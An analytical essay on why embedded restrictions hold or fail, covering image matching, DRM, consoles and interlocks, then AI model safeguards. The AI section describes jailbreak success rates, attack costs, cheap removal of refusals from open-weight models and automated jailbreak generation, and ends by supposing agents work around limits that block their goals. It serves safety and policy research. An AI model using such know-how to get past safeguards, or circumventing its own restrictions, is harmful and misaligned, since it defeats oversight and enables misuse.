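Online platforms use digital fingerprints to find known abuse images. Microsoft and Hany Farid, then a professor at Dartmouth College, developed the best-known system, PhotoDNA, in 2009. It converts a picture to a standard size in black and white, divides it into a grid and calculates numbers that describe the shading in each part. These numbers are the picture's fingerprint, and they change very little if someone resizes the picture or saves it at a lower quality. The platform compares the fingerprint with those of images that analysts have confirmed as illegal, and treats a close enough result as a match.

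American law requires companies to report abuse images they discover to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC), but not to search for them. Congress had a legal reason to leave searching voluntary, because courts might treat mandatory searches as government searches that need a warrant, and prosecutors could then lose the evidence. Britain's regulator has gone further since March 2025, with codes that tell large or risky services to check publicly shared images against known abuse images.

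NCMEC received 36.2 million reports in 2023. Meta's Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp sent about 85% of them, and Apple sent 267. These numbers show which companies are looking for illegal images, but they don't measure what share of those images the platforms catch.

Screening for illegal images can depend heavily on a few companies, as a legal change in Europe showed. In December 2020, new privacy rules made it doubtful whether messaging services could legally scan messages. Facebook stopped scanning in the European Union, while several other companies continued. Over the next 18 weeks, EU-related reports to NCMEC fell by 58%. Legislators passed a temporary exemption in July 2021, and Facebook later resumed scanning. There is no reason to think that abuse itself fell by half, so Facebook's decision apparently removed more than half of the reports.

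Farid, a developer of PhotoDNA, has estimated its false-positive rate at about one in 50 billion. A platform receiving five billion images a day would then get one false match every ten days. The estimate covers only the matching. Irish police received 4,192 referrals from NCMEC in 2020 and confirmed 852 of them (20%) as abuse material. They classed 471 (11%) as false positives. The referrals included material that companies had found by other means, so the Irish figures don't refute Farid's, but they show that a whole reporting system can be much less reliable than the image matching within it.

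Matching also misses every image that isn't on the list, including new photographs and most AI-generated pictures. To find those, some companies use classifiers, programs that estimate what an unfamiliar picture shows. Classifiers can flag innocent pictures. In 2021 a father in San Francisco photographed his son's swollen groin for a doctor, and Google's software flagged the photographs. Police cleared him, but Google refused to restore his account, as *The New York Times* reported the following year.

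Encryption creates another gap because a platform can't compare pictures it can't read. Meta began encrypting Messenger conversations by default in December 2023. Reports to NCMEC fell to 20.5 million in 2024, though much of the drop came from a change that let companies combine related reports. NCMEC counted 29.2 million separate incidents in 2024, still about 7 million fewer than the number of reports it received in 2023, and attributed part of the decline to encryption.

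### Apple's withdrawn plan

Apple tried to reconcile matching with privacy by moving part of the work to the phone. Under the plan it announced on 5 August 2021, an iPhone would compare each photo's fingerprint with an encrypted list before uploading the photo to iCloud, Apple's online storage service. The phone would attach the encrypted result to the photo. Apple could read the results only once an account reached about 30 matches. An employee would then look at the matching pictures and, if they were illegal, close the account and report it to NCMEC.

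Apple had taken false positives seriously. In a test on 100 million ordinary photos, its software produced three false matches. At that rate, someone with 10,000 photos would have about a 0.03% chance of at least one false match, so about 300,000 people in a billion would still be affected. Requiring 30 matches before flagging an account almost eliminates the problem. Even with an error rate of one in a million, someone with a million photos would expect one false match, and the chance of 30 or more would be less than 1 in 10³² if errors were independent. They wouldn't be fully independent, since people take many similar pictures, but Apple's promise of less than one wrongly flagged account in a trillion per year left a wide margin for this.

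That calculation covers only accidental matches. Within two weeks, researchers had found the fingerprinting software on existing iPhones and made different pictures to which it gave the same fingerprint. Apple replied that the software wasn't the final version and that a second check on its servers would catch such cases.

Most critics were more worried about the list. More than 90 civil society groups urged Apple to drop the plan, arguing that once phones could search for one kind of picture, governments would demand searches for others. Apple said it would refuse, but critics doubted that it could if a law required the searches. Apple also said it would include only fingerprints that child-safety organisations in at least two countries had supplied.

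Apple postponed the plan in September 2021 and abandoned it in December 2022. In 2023 its director of user privacy, Erik Neuenschwander, gave much the same reason as the critics, writing that scanning for one type of content could lead to bulk surveillance. Victims of abuse sued Apple in 2024 for not carrying out the plan.

### Concentration, legal duties and honest users

Apple's experience complicates the prediction that companies withdraw screening because of its error rates. By Apple's own figures, false positives would have affected hardly any honest users. Users objected to having a scanner on a device they owned and thought of as private. Platforms had been matching pictures on their own servers for a decade with far less protest, though those searches covered many more people. Adobe's customers also complained about the banknote detector, but they had less to fear from it because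 it doesn't report anyone and has little use beyond banknotes.

Banknote detection has lasted without a general legal duty because a few manufacturers can cover much of the market at almost no cost. Image matching also relies on a small number of companies, but its coverage can shrink suddenly if one of them stops matching or encrypts its service. A legal duty would help most with DNA, because there are too many suppliers for the few that screen voluntarily to cover the market, and each can save money by not screening.

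## Comparing the cases factor by factor

In 1843 the philosopher John Stuart Mill described two ways to look for a cause. The method of difference compares two cases alike in everything except one circumstance and the outcome. The method of agreement looks for the one circumstance shared by cases with the same outcome. Social scientists adopted both in the 1970s for questions with too few cases for ordinary statistics, although Mill had said that nobody should use them in the social sciences, according to Kurzman (2025). They are still useful for comparing embedded restrictions, as long as readers can dispute the scores.

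### The scoring rule

Geddes (1990), in *How the Cases You Choose Affect the Answers You Get*, rated developing countries from 1 to 4 on how far they repressed trade unions. Geddes printed the criteria for each score and accepted that experts might move a country up or down a category. The scoring rule below also states its criteria, and experts might likewise move a case up or down a category. Restrictions that score high on a factor should be more likely to survive, except on incentive and error rate, where a high score should mean they are less likely to.

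| Factor | High | Medium | Low |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incentive | At least a tenth of users would gain over $100 a year, or meet the limit most days | Many people would gain less, or a few would gain a lot | Few people want the use, and they gain little |
| Update control | The maker can change products in use, and anyone who refuses loses the service | The maker can make repairs, but users can refuse or old copies stay open | The maker can change only new products |
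| Tamper resistance | Users never hold the mechanism, or it is in hardware built to withstand its owner | Altering it takes special skill or equipment | Little in the design resists alteration |
| Legal backing | The law requires it and officials check individual users | The law requires it or bans circumvention, without such checks | Neither |
| Concentration | Five or fewer firms supply most of the market | More firms, nearly all under one rule or licence | Many firms, some of them under no rule |
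| Error rate | It regularly blocks ordinary use | It blocks a recognisable minority | Complaints are rare |

Legal backing leaves out punishment for the underlying act, such as theft or counterfeiting, which surely deters some people too.

A restriction "held" if it stopped at least half of the restricted use for as long as its maker needed. It "delayed" use if it did so for at least a tenth of that time, and was "broken" if it lasted less than that. It was "withdrawn" if its maker or a government dropped it. Hardly anyone has counted restricted use on consoles and phones, so I judged their outcomes by how soon ordinary owners could get a public break, relative to how long the console or software version was current.

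| Case | Incentive | Update control | Tamper resistance | Legal backing | Concentration | Error rate | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PC software, 1980s | High | Low | Low | Low | Low | High | Withdrawn |
| Music CDs | High | Low | Low | Medium | High | High | Broken |
| DVD | High | Low | Low | Medium | Medium | Medium | Delayed |
| Blu-ray and HD DVD | High | Medium | Medium | Medium | Medium | Medium | Broken |
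| Pay-TV cards | High | High | High | Medium | High | Low | Held |
| PC games (Denuvo) | High | Medium | Medium | Medium | High | Medium | Delayed |
| Wii | High | Medium | Low | Medium | High | Low | Broken |
| Xbox 360 | High | Medium | High | Medium | High | Low | Delayed |
| PlayStation 3 | High | Medium | Medium | Medium | High | Low | Delayed |
| Xbox One | Medium | Medium | High | Medium | High | Low | Held |
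| iPhone (iOS 26) | Low | Medium | High | Low | High | Low | Held |
| Nvidia mining limit | High | Medium | Medium | Low | High | Low | Delayed |
| GPS limits | Low | Low | Low | Medium | Medium | Low | Held |
| Car immobilisers | Medium | Low | Medium | Medium | Medium | Low | Held |
| Breath-test interlocks (first trial) | High | Medium | Medium | High | Medium | Medium | Held |
| Diesel controls | High | Medium | Low | Medium | High | High | Withdrawal under way |
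| Seat-belt interlock | High | Low | Low | Medium | High | High | Withdrawn |
| DJI flight blocks | Medium | Medium | Medium | Low | High | Medium | Withdrawn |
| Banknote detectors | Medium | Medium | Medium | Low | High | Low | Held, probably |
| DNA screening | Medium | High | High | Low | Low | Medium | Not known |

The table leaves out streaming and the matching of abuse images because nobody has published how much gets past them. The same data is missing for DNA screening, but the table includes it because it is needed for comparison with banknotes.

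Several outcomes are debatable. Immobilisers barely count as held because thefts of protected models fell by 51%, and subtracting the thefts that moved to older cars from that fall would put them below the threshold. The Wii counts as broken, although few owners seem to have bypassed its restrictions. The Xbox 360 counts as delayed based on how long hobbyists took, although pirates succeeded sooner. Diesel controls would have counted as held until 2019, when about 85% of pickups still had them.

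### Tamper resistance and incentive: three consoles

The Wii and the Xbox 360 nearly meet the requirements of the method of difference. They went on sale a year apart, neither let owners run Linux, and their scores differ only on tamper resistance. The Wii's restrictions lasted one month and the Xbox 360's lasted twelve, so stronger tamper resistance seems to have protected the Xbox 360 for about eleven more months.

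The PlayStation 3 also differs from the Xbox 360 only on tamper resistance, but its weaker lock lasted nearly four times as long. At face value, the two comparisons contradict each other. The explanation is probably a difference in incentive too small to show on a three-point scale. Official Linux may have satisfied the hobbyists, but it gave pirates nothing, so the PlayStation 3 still scores high on incentive. The pair is therefore some evidence that incentive matters, even though the scores don't show it.

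The PlayStation 3's design stayed nearly the same after Sony dropped Linux, so comparing the console before and after largely controls for design. But this is a single case, and Sony introduced a cheaper model around the same time.

### Update control: DVD, Blu-ray and pay-TV

Studios protected the same kind of film with a fixed lock on DVD and a renewable one on Blu-ray. The fixed lock lasted three years and the renewable one less than a year. The method of difference would imply that the ability to make repairs shortened the lock's life by at least two years, which is hard to believe.

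Seawright's *Beyond Mill* explains what goes wrong in such comparisons. The Blu-ray lock was repaired and the DVD lock was not, but the difference in how long they lasted is the effect of repairs only if Blu-ray without repairs would have lasted exactly as long as DVD did. It probably wouldn't have, since pirates were better equipped by 2006. The comparison would also work if all the other differences cancelled out or barely mattered, but we could know that only if we already knew what makes locks fail. Seawright concludes that these conditions are implausible for almost any comparison in the social sciences.

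Seawright still thinks comparison can help explain why the same cause has different effects in different places. Blu-ray and pay-TV both had renewable locks, but only pay-TV's repairs reached existing customers quickly, which fits the break-even model. Pay-TV also scores higher on tamper resistance and concentration, though, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of faster repairs.

### Concentration and errors: banknotes, DNA and drones

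Banknote detectors and DNA screening both stop rare misuse, and both have relied mainly on suppliers agreeing to adopt them. A few firms can cover most of the market for products that can copy banknotes, while about 200 firms supply synthetic DNA, so voluntary coverage seems much easier to achieve when a market has few suppliers.

Cost could explain the same difference, since screening is nearly free for copier makers but not for DNA suppliers. Whether there were five suppliers or two hundred, they might all screen if it were free and refuse if it were expensive. Neither system has a count of misuse, so the comparison measures coverage and gives little evidence of how much harm each one prevents.

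Banknote detectors also closely match DJI's flight blocks. Dominant firms installed both without a general legal duty, and the scores differ only on error rate. The detectors, which make fewer errors, have already lasted about twice as long as DJI's blocks did. That supports the prediction that errors lead to withdrawal, but central banks also had a lasting reason to keep the detectors, and DJI had no partner with a similar interest. Market concentration also made withdrawal easy, because DJI's decision alone removed the blocks from most of the American market.

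### Enforcement: breath-test interlocks and diesel controls

Breath-test interlocks and diesel controls both restrict drivers who often don't want them. Officials in the first Maryland trial watched individual drivers, while the Environmental Protection Agency mostly pursued the sellers of tampering tools. About 15% of pickup owners removed the diesel controls, while the interlock programme cut alcohol violations by 64%, leaving about a third. The first figure measures removals and the second measures violations, so the lower figure for diesel doesn't show that its controls worked better. Drivers with several alcohol offences are also much harder to restrain than ordinary truck buyers.

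The two Maryland trials are the closest comparison available for any of the six factors. The programme worked less well in the second trial, where monitoring had lapsed, though chance may explain part of the difference. Close monitoring is also hard to extend from a few hundred drivers to millions of truck owners, whereas a pay-TV operator can cut off pirates everywhere with one broadcast.

### Which factors matter most

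Of the 19 cases with a known outcome, seven held. They divide as follows:

| Factor | Held among high scores | Held among medium scores | Held among low scores |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Incentive | 2 of 13 | 3 of 4 | 2 of 2 |
| Update control | 1 of 1 | 4 of 12 | 2 of 6 |
| Tamper resistance | 3 of 4 | 3 of 8 | 1 of 7 |
| Legal backing | 1 of 1 | 4 of 13 | 2 of 5 |
| Concentration | 4 of 13 | 3 of 5 | 0 of 1 |
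| Error rate | 0 of 4 | 1 of 5 | 6 of 10 |

The incentive to get around a restriction separates the cases that held from those that failed better than any other factor. Part of this difference comes from five restrictions on films, music and software, none of which held. The incentive to break them was high, but the works were also easy to copy once somebody had broken the lock. The pattern remains when those five are excluded, since two of the eight other restrictions with a high incentive held, compared with five of the six with a lower one.

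Pay-TV cards and breath-test interlocks were the only two restrictions that held despite a high incentive to get around them. The pay-TV operator could disable a pirate's card, and Maryland's officials could suspend a driver who broke the rules. Update control and legal enforcement therefore look like substitutes, since both let somebody keep acting against people who evade the restriction. In these cases, the weaker forms didn't help: restrictions held no more often with repairs that users could refuse than with no repairs, and no more often with laws that lacked checks on individuals than with no law.

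A tolerable error rate looks necessary for a restriction to survive, because none of the four with a high error rate did. But people also had a strong incentive to get around all four, partly to escape false alarms, so the effects of error rate and incentive are hard to separate.

Tamper resistance correlates with survival but mostly seems to delay a break. Three strongly protected products held, but people had less incentive to break two of them, the Xbox One and the iPhone, and the third, pay-TV, received updates. The Xbox 360 had strong protection without either advantage, and it lasted a year. GPS limits held despite scoring low on tamper resistance, so strong protection isn't necessary when few people want the restricted use.

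Either market concentration or a legal mandate can get a restriction installed. The European Union needed a law to get immobilisers into every new car, while a few firms were enough for the banknote restriction. Neither guarantees that a restriction will last.

On this evidence, the factors rank roughly in this order:

1. Incentive to circumvent.
2. Update control that users can't refuse, or legal enforcement against individual users.
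3. Error rate.
4. Tamper resistance.
5. Supplier concentration, which matters more for coverage than for durability.
6. Laws that ban circumvention without checks on individual users.

The top two rankings are the most secure because evidence outside the table also supports them. The Dutch immobiliser study supports the first, and the Maryland trials support the enforcement part of the second. A few different scores could easily change the order of the rest.

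### How much could be chance?

If chance alone had decided which seven restrictions held, at least five of the six with a lower incentive to get around them would have held about 1% of the time. But incentive showed the strongest pattern of the six factors, and each factor could be divided at two points. If those 12 comparisons were independent, chance would produce at least one pattern this strong about 11% of the time. The scoring also came after the outcomes were known, which makes a pattern easier to find. Counting immobilisers and banknote detectors as failures would raise the 1% to 15%.

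Qualitative comparative analysis (QCA) is a more formal way to compare 10 to 50 cases. Researchers group the cases by their combination of factors and look for combinations that consistently lead to the outcome. *Qualitative Comparative Analysis for Qualitative Field Research* (Rubinson and Ragin, 2025) presents QCA as a way to describe cases and warns against using it to measure each factor's separate effect. QCA therefore couldn't produce the ranking above, but it does show how limited the evidence is. Even if each score is reduced to high or not high, six factors allow 2⁶ = 64 combinations, and the 20 cases cover only 11 of them.

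Gaps like these can make a factor look necessary when it has hardly been tested. *Qualitative Comparative Analysis, Necessary Conditions, and Limited Diversity* (Cooper and Glaesser, 2016) discusses a study of ten attempts to shame countries into protecting fish stocks. Every successful attempt had the backing of scientific advisers. But the attempts without that backing covered only one of the 16 possible combinations of the other factors, so success may have been possible in the other 15. Supplier concentration has the same problem here. No restriction is known to have held where concentration was low, but only one such case has a known outcome.

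Researchers also disagree about whether QCA can tell a real pattern from a random one. Gibson and Vann (2016), in *The Bootstrapped Robustness Assessment for Qualitative Comparative Analysis*, applied it to many random data sets and often found a pattern anyway. On average, each extra case they required per combination roughly halved the odds of a false result. Requiring even two cases per combination here would remove pay-TV and breath-test interlocks, which are each the only example of their combination. That would also remove the evidence that update control and enforcement can overcome a high incentive. Mkrtchyan and Thiem, in *A Phantom Menace*, call the worry about random data unfounded, because chance can reproduce any data set that a real cause generates. If so, the table alone can't show whether a pattern is real, and that has to be settled with evidence from within each case.

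Lieberson (1991), in *Small N's and big conclusions*, lists four assumptions behind Mill's methods when cases are few, and restrictions violate all of them:

- Chance plays no part. But luck seems to have had a lot to do with when crackers broke each PC game.
- Nobody makes errors of measurement. But several of the outcomes are doubtful.
- There is only one cause. But GPS limits and pay-TV cards lasted for different reasons.
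- Causes don't interact. But the value of a repair depends on whether users can refuse it.

### Which cases get noticed

The cases are also not a random sample of restrictions. Gisselquist, in *Paired Comparison and Theory Development*, notes that guidance on comparing pairs tends to assume a known population to choose from, and nobody has a list of all embedded restrictions. People write about hacked consoles but rarely about microwave ovens that won't run with the door open. Adding successful restrictions like this would probably strengthen the finding on incentive, since few people want to use an open microwave. It would also make restrictions in general look more durable. The 20 cases are not fully independent either. The two disc formats had the same studios, and many of the same hackers worked on the different consoles, so there are perhaps a dozen separate cases.

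Studying only famous failures can make a factor look like a cause when it isn't. Geddes describes scholars who saw that five fast-growing economies all kept their unions weak and concluded that this helped growth. In a wider sample that included slow-growing countries, the relationship disappeared. Here, the law banned circumventing all three of the broken restrictions, but four of the seven that held had the same level of legal backing. Someone who studied only the three failures might conclude that such bans weaken restrictions.

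Makers also tend to put their strongest protection where they expect the most attacks, which can make good protection look useless. *Empirically Evaluating the Effect of Security Precautions on Cyber Incidents* (Gandal, Moore and colleagues) found this in a survey of 993 Israeli firms. In the raw data, firms with more security precautions had more cyber incidents, partly because many had added the precautions after an attack. To correct for this, the paper treated full compliance with government guidance from 2017 as a sign that a firm had probably taken precautions earlier. After the correction, more precautions meant fewer incidents. For the firms most at risk, adopting six basic measures cut the estimated chance of an incident from 80% to 42%.

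The same bias probably makes tamper resistance look weaker here than it is. Pay-TV operators strengthened their cards because pirates kept attacking them, while makers of GPS receivers had little reason to strengthen theirs. This bias affects the Dutch immobiliser study less because the European mandate covered every model.

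## Tests of safeguards in AI models

AI models allow an unusually direct comparison between a restriction that its maker can keep repairing and one that nobody can repair. Developers train hosted and open-weight models to refuse many of the same requests, but a hosted model stays on the developer's servers, while copies of an open-weight model end up on computers the developer can't reach.

### The layers around a hosted model

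A developer that wants a hosted model to refuse help with biological weapons, for example, usually relies on several layers:

1. During training, the developer teaches the model to decline prohibited requests. The refusal then comes from the model's own parameters.
2. Classifiers, which are separate programs, check the user's request and the model's reply. If they rate the exchange as dangerous, the service blocks it.
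3. Staff and software look for suspicious patterns across an account's conversations and can ban the user.
4. The developer searches for jailbreaks, the techniques that get past the other layers, and may pay outsiders to report them. It then changes the model or the classifiers on its servers, and the repair reaches every user at once.

A universal jailbreak works across a wide range of prohibited requests. It is the closest equivalent to a class break, because anyone who has it can reuse it with almost no effort until the developer fixes the flaw.

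In Anthropic's published tests, 86% of jailbreak attempts succeeded against a model that had only its trained refusals. Adding classifiers cut the success rate to 4.4%, so the classifiers stopped about 95% of the attempts that got past the trained refusals.

A 4.4% success rate is still high if an attacker can keep trying. Twenty independent attempts would give a 59% chance of at least one success. Account monitoring is useful mainly because it limits the number of attempts. If each attempt carried a 5% risk of a ban, an attacker would have only a 36% chance of completing all twenty without being banned.

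### Anthropic's classifiers

Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes classifiers trained on artificial examples that the company generated from written rules about what its models may help with. A prototype withstood thousands of hours of attacks by red-teamers, people who test a system by trying to defeat it. But it refused too many harmless requests and needed a lot of extra computing. Anthropic reduced both problems in a later version, and again in a second generation described in *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*.

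| | First generation | Second generation |
|---|---|---|
| Human testing | Thousands of hours on the prototype, then a bounty programme | Over 1,700 hours and 198,000 attempts |
| Universal jailbreaks found | One, in the bounty programme | None |
| Harmless requests wrongly refused | 0.38% more than before | 0.05% |
| Extra computing | 23.7% | About 1% |

The first generation of classifiers judged requests and replies separately. Judging them together more than halved the number of successful jailbreaks but required half again as much computation. Anthropic offset that increase by checking in two stages. The first stage screens every exchange using numbers that the model already calculates while it writes, so it adds almost no computation. Only suspicious exchanges go to the classifiers that need more. The first stage can therefore raise many false alarms without refusing anybody, which is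 how an easy second check was expected to help with rare misuse.

According to *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), Anthropic's paper on the second generation, the final system uses a fortieth of the computation needed to run the full classifier on every exchange. That fits the other figures, since the original 23.7% increased by half is about 36%, and a fortieth of that is roughly 1%.

Finding no universal jailbreak in 1,700 hours is good evidence, but the failure rate could still be fairly high. If every hour of testing had the same chance of success, the result would be compatible, at 95% confidence, with a rate as high as one universal jailbreak about every 570 hours. Ten people working full time could work that many hours in less than two weeks.

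The definition was also strict, since a universal jailbreak had to get the model to answer all eight test questions in as much detail as an unprotected model would. The testers did find one high-risk vulnerability. The company was also testing its own product.

Jailbreaks can also make the model less useful to the attacker. On a test of advanced science questions, some jailbreaks cut a model's score from 74% to as low as 32%. This reduces the incentive to get around safeguards, but other jailbreaks lowered the score less, and attackers have good reason to look for those.

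### How long experts need

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) measures safeguards by the time its experts need to find a universal jailbreak. By December 2025 it had found one in every system it had tested, according to AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*. AISI compared two leading models, released six months apart, on requests about biological misuse. Finding a universal jailbreak took 10 minutes for the first model and more than seven hours for the second, about 40 times as long.

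That is a large improvement, but it isn't a steady trend across the industry. The 10-minute result came from a flaw that was already public, whereas the later model required a new jailbreak. The comparison also covers one of the best-defended subjects. *State of Jailbreaks* (2025), by Xander Davies, who leads AISI's red team, reports jailbreak times of about five hours for biological misuse and 10 minutes for other harmful content.

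The newest published figure, from May 2026, is the roughly six hours the red team needed to get hacking advice from OpenAI's latest ChatGPT, according to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026). That would be a big advance if hacking safeguards were previously as weak as the 10-minute figure suggests. But the newspaper doesn't say whether the team used the same standard of success, so we can't tell whether the best safeguards are still improving or have levelled off at several hours.

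Even at $500 an hour, seven hours of expert work would cost only $3,500. AISI expects a novice to take far longer, which matters because experts are scarce. Its testers work with the companies' agreement, so their times are probably a poor measure of how much account bans would slow a real attacker.

How much a universal jailbreak matters depends heavily on how fast the developer fixes it. Suppose an attacker needs one day to find each new jailbreak and the developer takes a week to notice and fix it. The model would be open to that attacker seven days out of every eight. If noticing and fixing it took an hour, the model would be open only about 4% of the time. Game crackers usually publish their work, so the maker learns that there is something to fix. Somebody planning a weapon would keep a jailbreak secret, and the developer would have to discover it through monitoring.

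A model's capability only weakly predicts how hard it is to jailbreak. Using data from a public competition, AISI found that differences in capability accounted for only about 10% of the variation in resistance to attacks. AISI attributes the strength of safeguards mostly to how much effort the developer puts into them.

### What changes when the developer releases the weights

Once people can download a model, they can run it without the classifiers or the developer's account monitoring. The trained refusals come with the download, but AISI found that basic techniques can remove them cheaply. The developer can fix its next model but not the copies people already have. Davies estimates that open-weight models are about 15 times easier to compromise than closed ones.

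Some hosted models share part of this weakness. AISI warns that developers may also create vulnerabilities when they let customers retrain a hosted model. But the developer can monitor what those customers do and withdraw the option to retrain.

The scoring rule for the older cases gives very different results for the two kinds of model:

| Factor | Hosted models | Open-weight models |
|---|---|---|
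| Incentive | Medium: few users want help with weapons, but some want it badly | Medium |
| Update control | High | Low |
| Tamper resistance | High: users never hold the mechanism | Low, or medium with filtered training data |
| Legal backing | Low in most places | Low in most places |
| Concentration | High among the leading developers | Low |
| Error rate | Medium: biologists and security researchers meet refusals | Medium at release, but users can remove refusals |

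Hosted models score the same as DNA screening except on concentration. As with DNA screening, the main gap in the evidence is that nobody has published how much dangerous use gets past the safeguards, so it isn't possible to say whether the safeguards have held.

### Leaving dangerous knowledge out of the model

An open-weight model might resist tampering better if it never learned the dangerous material. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this idea in *Deep Ignorance* by training several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters, which is small by current standards.

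The researchers filtered the training text in two steps. A program searched every document for terms associated with biological threats, and more than 90% of documents contained too few of these terms to need further review. A classifier then checked the rest and removed those it rated as risky. The filtering took less than 1% as much computing as training. In the strictest version, the researchers skipped the classifier and removed everything the program had flagged, about 8% of the documents in the main training set.

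The filtered models did much worse than the unfiltered model on questions about biological threats, but about as well on other subjects. When the researchers tried to teach them the missing material, the filtered models resisted 10,000 steps of retraining on about 300 million tokens (words or word fragments). Earlier defences, which developers add after the main training, had usually failed within a few hundred steps. Retraining on unrelated text also undid the earlier kind of defence that the researchers tested, but it didn't restore the filtered models' missing knowledge.

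Each attack used 300 million tokens, about 0.05% of the 550 billion on which the models were originally trained, and took about 17 hours on two high-end chips. A well-funded group could afford a much larger attack. The test questions were also only an indirect measure of dangerous ability, because they tested factual knowledge and not the skill to carry out a project.

O'Brien and colleagues also acknowledge that a filtered model could use the missing information when they supplied it. An assistant that can search the web may therefore recover much of what the filter removed. Adding a second defence helped, but no combination of defences withstood retraining and outside information together. The researchers point out that the model may add little for someone who can already find the information. That is less reassuring if the hard part is understanding or applying it.

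Later tests found that defences built into open weights generally erode under further retraining (Zloczower, Lenga and colleagues, *A Few Steps Further*, 2026; Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, 2026).

Filtering may be more durable in a hosted model, which users can't freely retrain. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a developer could leave dangerous knowledge out of the model and supply it to verified researchers from a separate database. The model's ability to use knowledge it is given is a weakness when the weights are open, but here it would reduce the number of legitimate requests that are refused.

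### The lead over open-weight models

A safeguard on a hosted model stops much less misuse once people can download an equally capable model. Switching to such a model counts as circumvention under the definition used for the older cases, even if nobody has broken the original safeguard.

By late 2025, open-weight models were four to eight months behind closed ones overall, according to outside data that AISI cites, and the gap had narrowed over the previous two years. In cybersecurity, AISI found that the lag was six to ten months through most of 2025 but had shrunk to four to seven months by mid-2026.

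These estimates use different tests, and neither is specific to biology. The gap in one dangerous skill could also be much wider than a general score suggests. Still, if the lag for a skill were four months, even a perfect safeguard on the leading hosted models would delay access to that skill by only about four months.

A delay of a few months would be long enough for most PC games, whose publishers lose practically nothing from a crack after twelve weeks. But a model that can help someone make a weapon doesn't become less dangerous as it gets older, so the value of the delay depends on how well governments and companies use it to strengthen their defences. AISI calls this period an "adaptation buffer". A few months might be enough to repair a piece of software, but it is very little time to prepare a country for a new disease.

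Gomes (2026) argues in *The Open-Weight Paradox* that restricting open-weight models without offering a supervised alternative could push users to providers and private computers that nobody monitors, and make countries without large data centres more dependent on foreign firms. As evidence that users would move, Gomes cites a survey in which 69% of organisations suspected or knew that their employees were using banned AI tools. Employees usually break such rules for convenience, so the survey is weaker evidence about people seeking help with weapons, who would avoid a supervised service anyway.

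### The weakest hosted model

Even among hosted models, a user can shop around. In July 2026 FAR.AI, a research non-profit, tested four leading models with an automated toolkit and estimated what an attacker using it would have to spend to find a universal jailbreak. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reports these results:

| Model | Estimated cost of a universal jailbreak |
|---|---:|
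| Grok 4.5 | $58 for all the subjects tested, $24 for hacking alone |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Under $300 |
| Claude Fable 5 | None found, probably over $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None found, probably over $14,000 |

FAR.AI counted a jailbreak as universal if it worked on more than three-quarters of the harmful requests in a subject, a lower bar than Anthropic's eight out of eight. The figures are for a low-effort attacker. For some models, expert help led to about ten times as many universal jailbreaks. FAR.AI also held back some attacks, so the models that were more expensive to jailbreak could be weaker than they look.

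An attacker who needs just one model to comply can do it for $58, however strong the other models' safeguards are. Having few suppliers helps only if all of them apply the restriction well, which should in principle be much easier to arrange among a handful of AI developers than among 200 DNA suppliers. FAR.AI says that every weakness it found has a defence already in use at another developer, and it has proposed a minimum standard that governments could require when they buy AI services.

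The law currently does little to make developers meet such a standard. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) found that most efforts to manage the risks were still voluntary, though a few jurisdictions were starting to turn some practices into law. Twelve companies published or updated safety frameworks in 2025. According to the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #76*, OpenAI said in mid-2026 that it was working with the US government on a repeatable process for releasing new models.

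European law leaves a gap around altered models. It presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ calculations, which gives the developer extra duties. Removing a model's refusals takes negligible computing by comparison, and Gomes points out that someone who does so would fall below the separate threshold at which altering a model brings duties. The law can still punish what that person does with the model after the restriction has failed.

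### Wrongly refused requests

Anthropic's reduction in false refusals, from 0.38% to 0.05% of harmless requests, matters a great deal at the scale of a popular service. For every 10 million harmless requests, it lowers the number of wrong refusals from 38,000 to 5,000. If there were also 100 dangerous requests and the newer classifiers caught them all, they would wrongly refuse 50 harmless requests for each dangerous one they stopped, compared with 1,000 in the earlier example of a 1% error rate.

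The average also doesn't show who those users are. SecureBio, a biosecurity group, tests models with 542 biology prompts written by experts. The prompts cover topics that SecureBio thinks nobody should get help with, research that it thinks only verified scientists should get help with, and harmless biology, including questions close to the restricted topics. SecureBio's *Longitudinal Tracking of BioTIER Performance* (2026) reports that one Anthropic model answered only about 37% of the harmless prompts in October 2026.

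Both figures can be right. If one request in 2,000 involved the kind of biology in SecureBio's test and the model refused 60% of those requests, the refusals would add only 0.03 percentage points to its overall refusal rate. Most customers wouldn't notice, but a biologist might find the model almost useless for some work. The biologist would then have a good reason to switch to an open-weight model, or to look for a jailbreak despite having no harmful purpose.

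In early November the same model's score rose to about 57%. SecureBio's chart doesn't explain the change, but it shows how much a hosted model's behaviour can shift after release. Because users don't have to install anything, a developer can quickly correct false positives or weaken a safeguard. Outsiders may not find out that a safeguard is weaker unless somebody keeps testing.

Safeguards should be easier to maintain on subjects with few innocent uses. AISI gives this as one reason why some kinds of misuse are easier to defend against than others. Hacking is harder to defend against because people who protect computer systems ask many of the same questions as people who attack them.

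### AI as a cheaper attacker

In most of the older cases, only a few people had the skill to find a way around the restrictions. AI makes that scarcity of skill a less reliable protection. It was already making ordinary software easier to exploit, and programs can now search for weaknesses in the safeguards of AI models too.

FAR.AI's toolkit ran several hundred thousand prompts, far more than a person could write and test by hand. In February 2026 AISI announced an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against even the best-defended systems. Developers can also use automated attacks, which Anthropic thinks could produce better training examples for its classifiers. But a developer has to stop nearly every attack, while an attacker may need only one to succeed, so automation may still help attackers more.

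AI can also make it easier to do without the restricted product. Some developers of specialised biology models publish only part of their methods, in some cases to limit misuse. AISI's *Can AI coding agents rebuild biological AI tools from a paper?* (2026) describes a test of whether AI agents can recreate such tools from what has been published. AISI expects agents to get better at this, which could undermine limits on access even if nobody steals or breaks anything. GovAI's *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape* adds that language models can help people remove safeguards from open-weight biology models.

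### When the restrained system works around the limit

An AI agent carries out long tasks with little supervision. Unlike a DVD player, which has no tendency to get around its own copy protection, an agent may get around a restriction that blocks the result it was trained to achieve, even if the user never wanted the restricted use.

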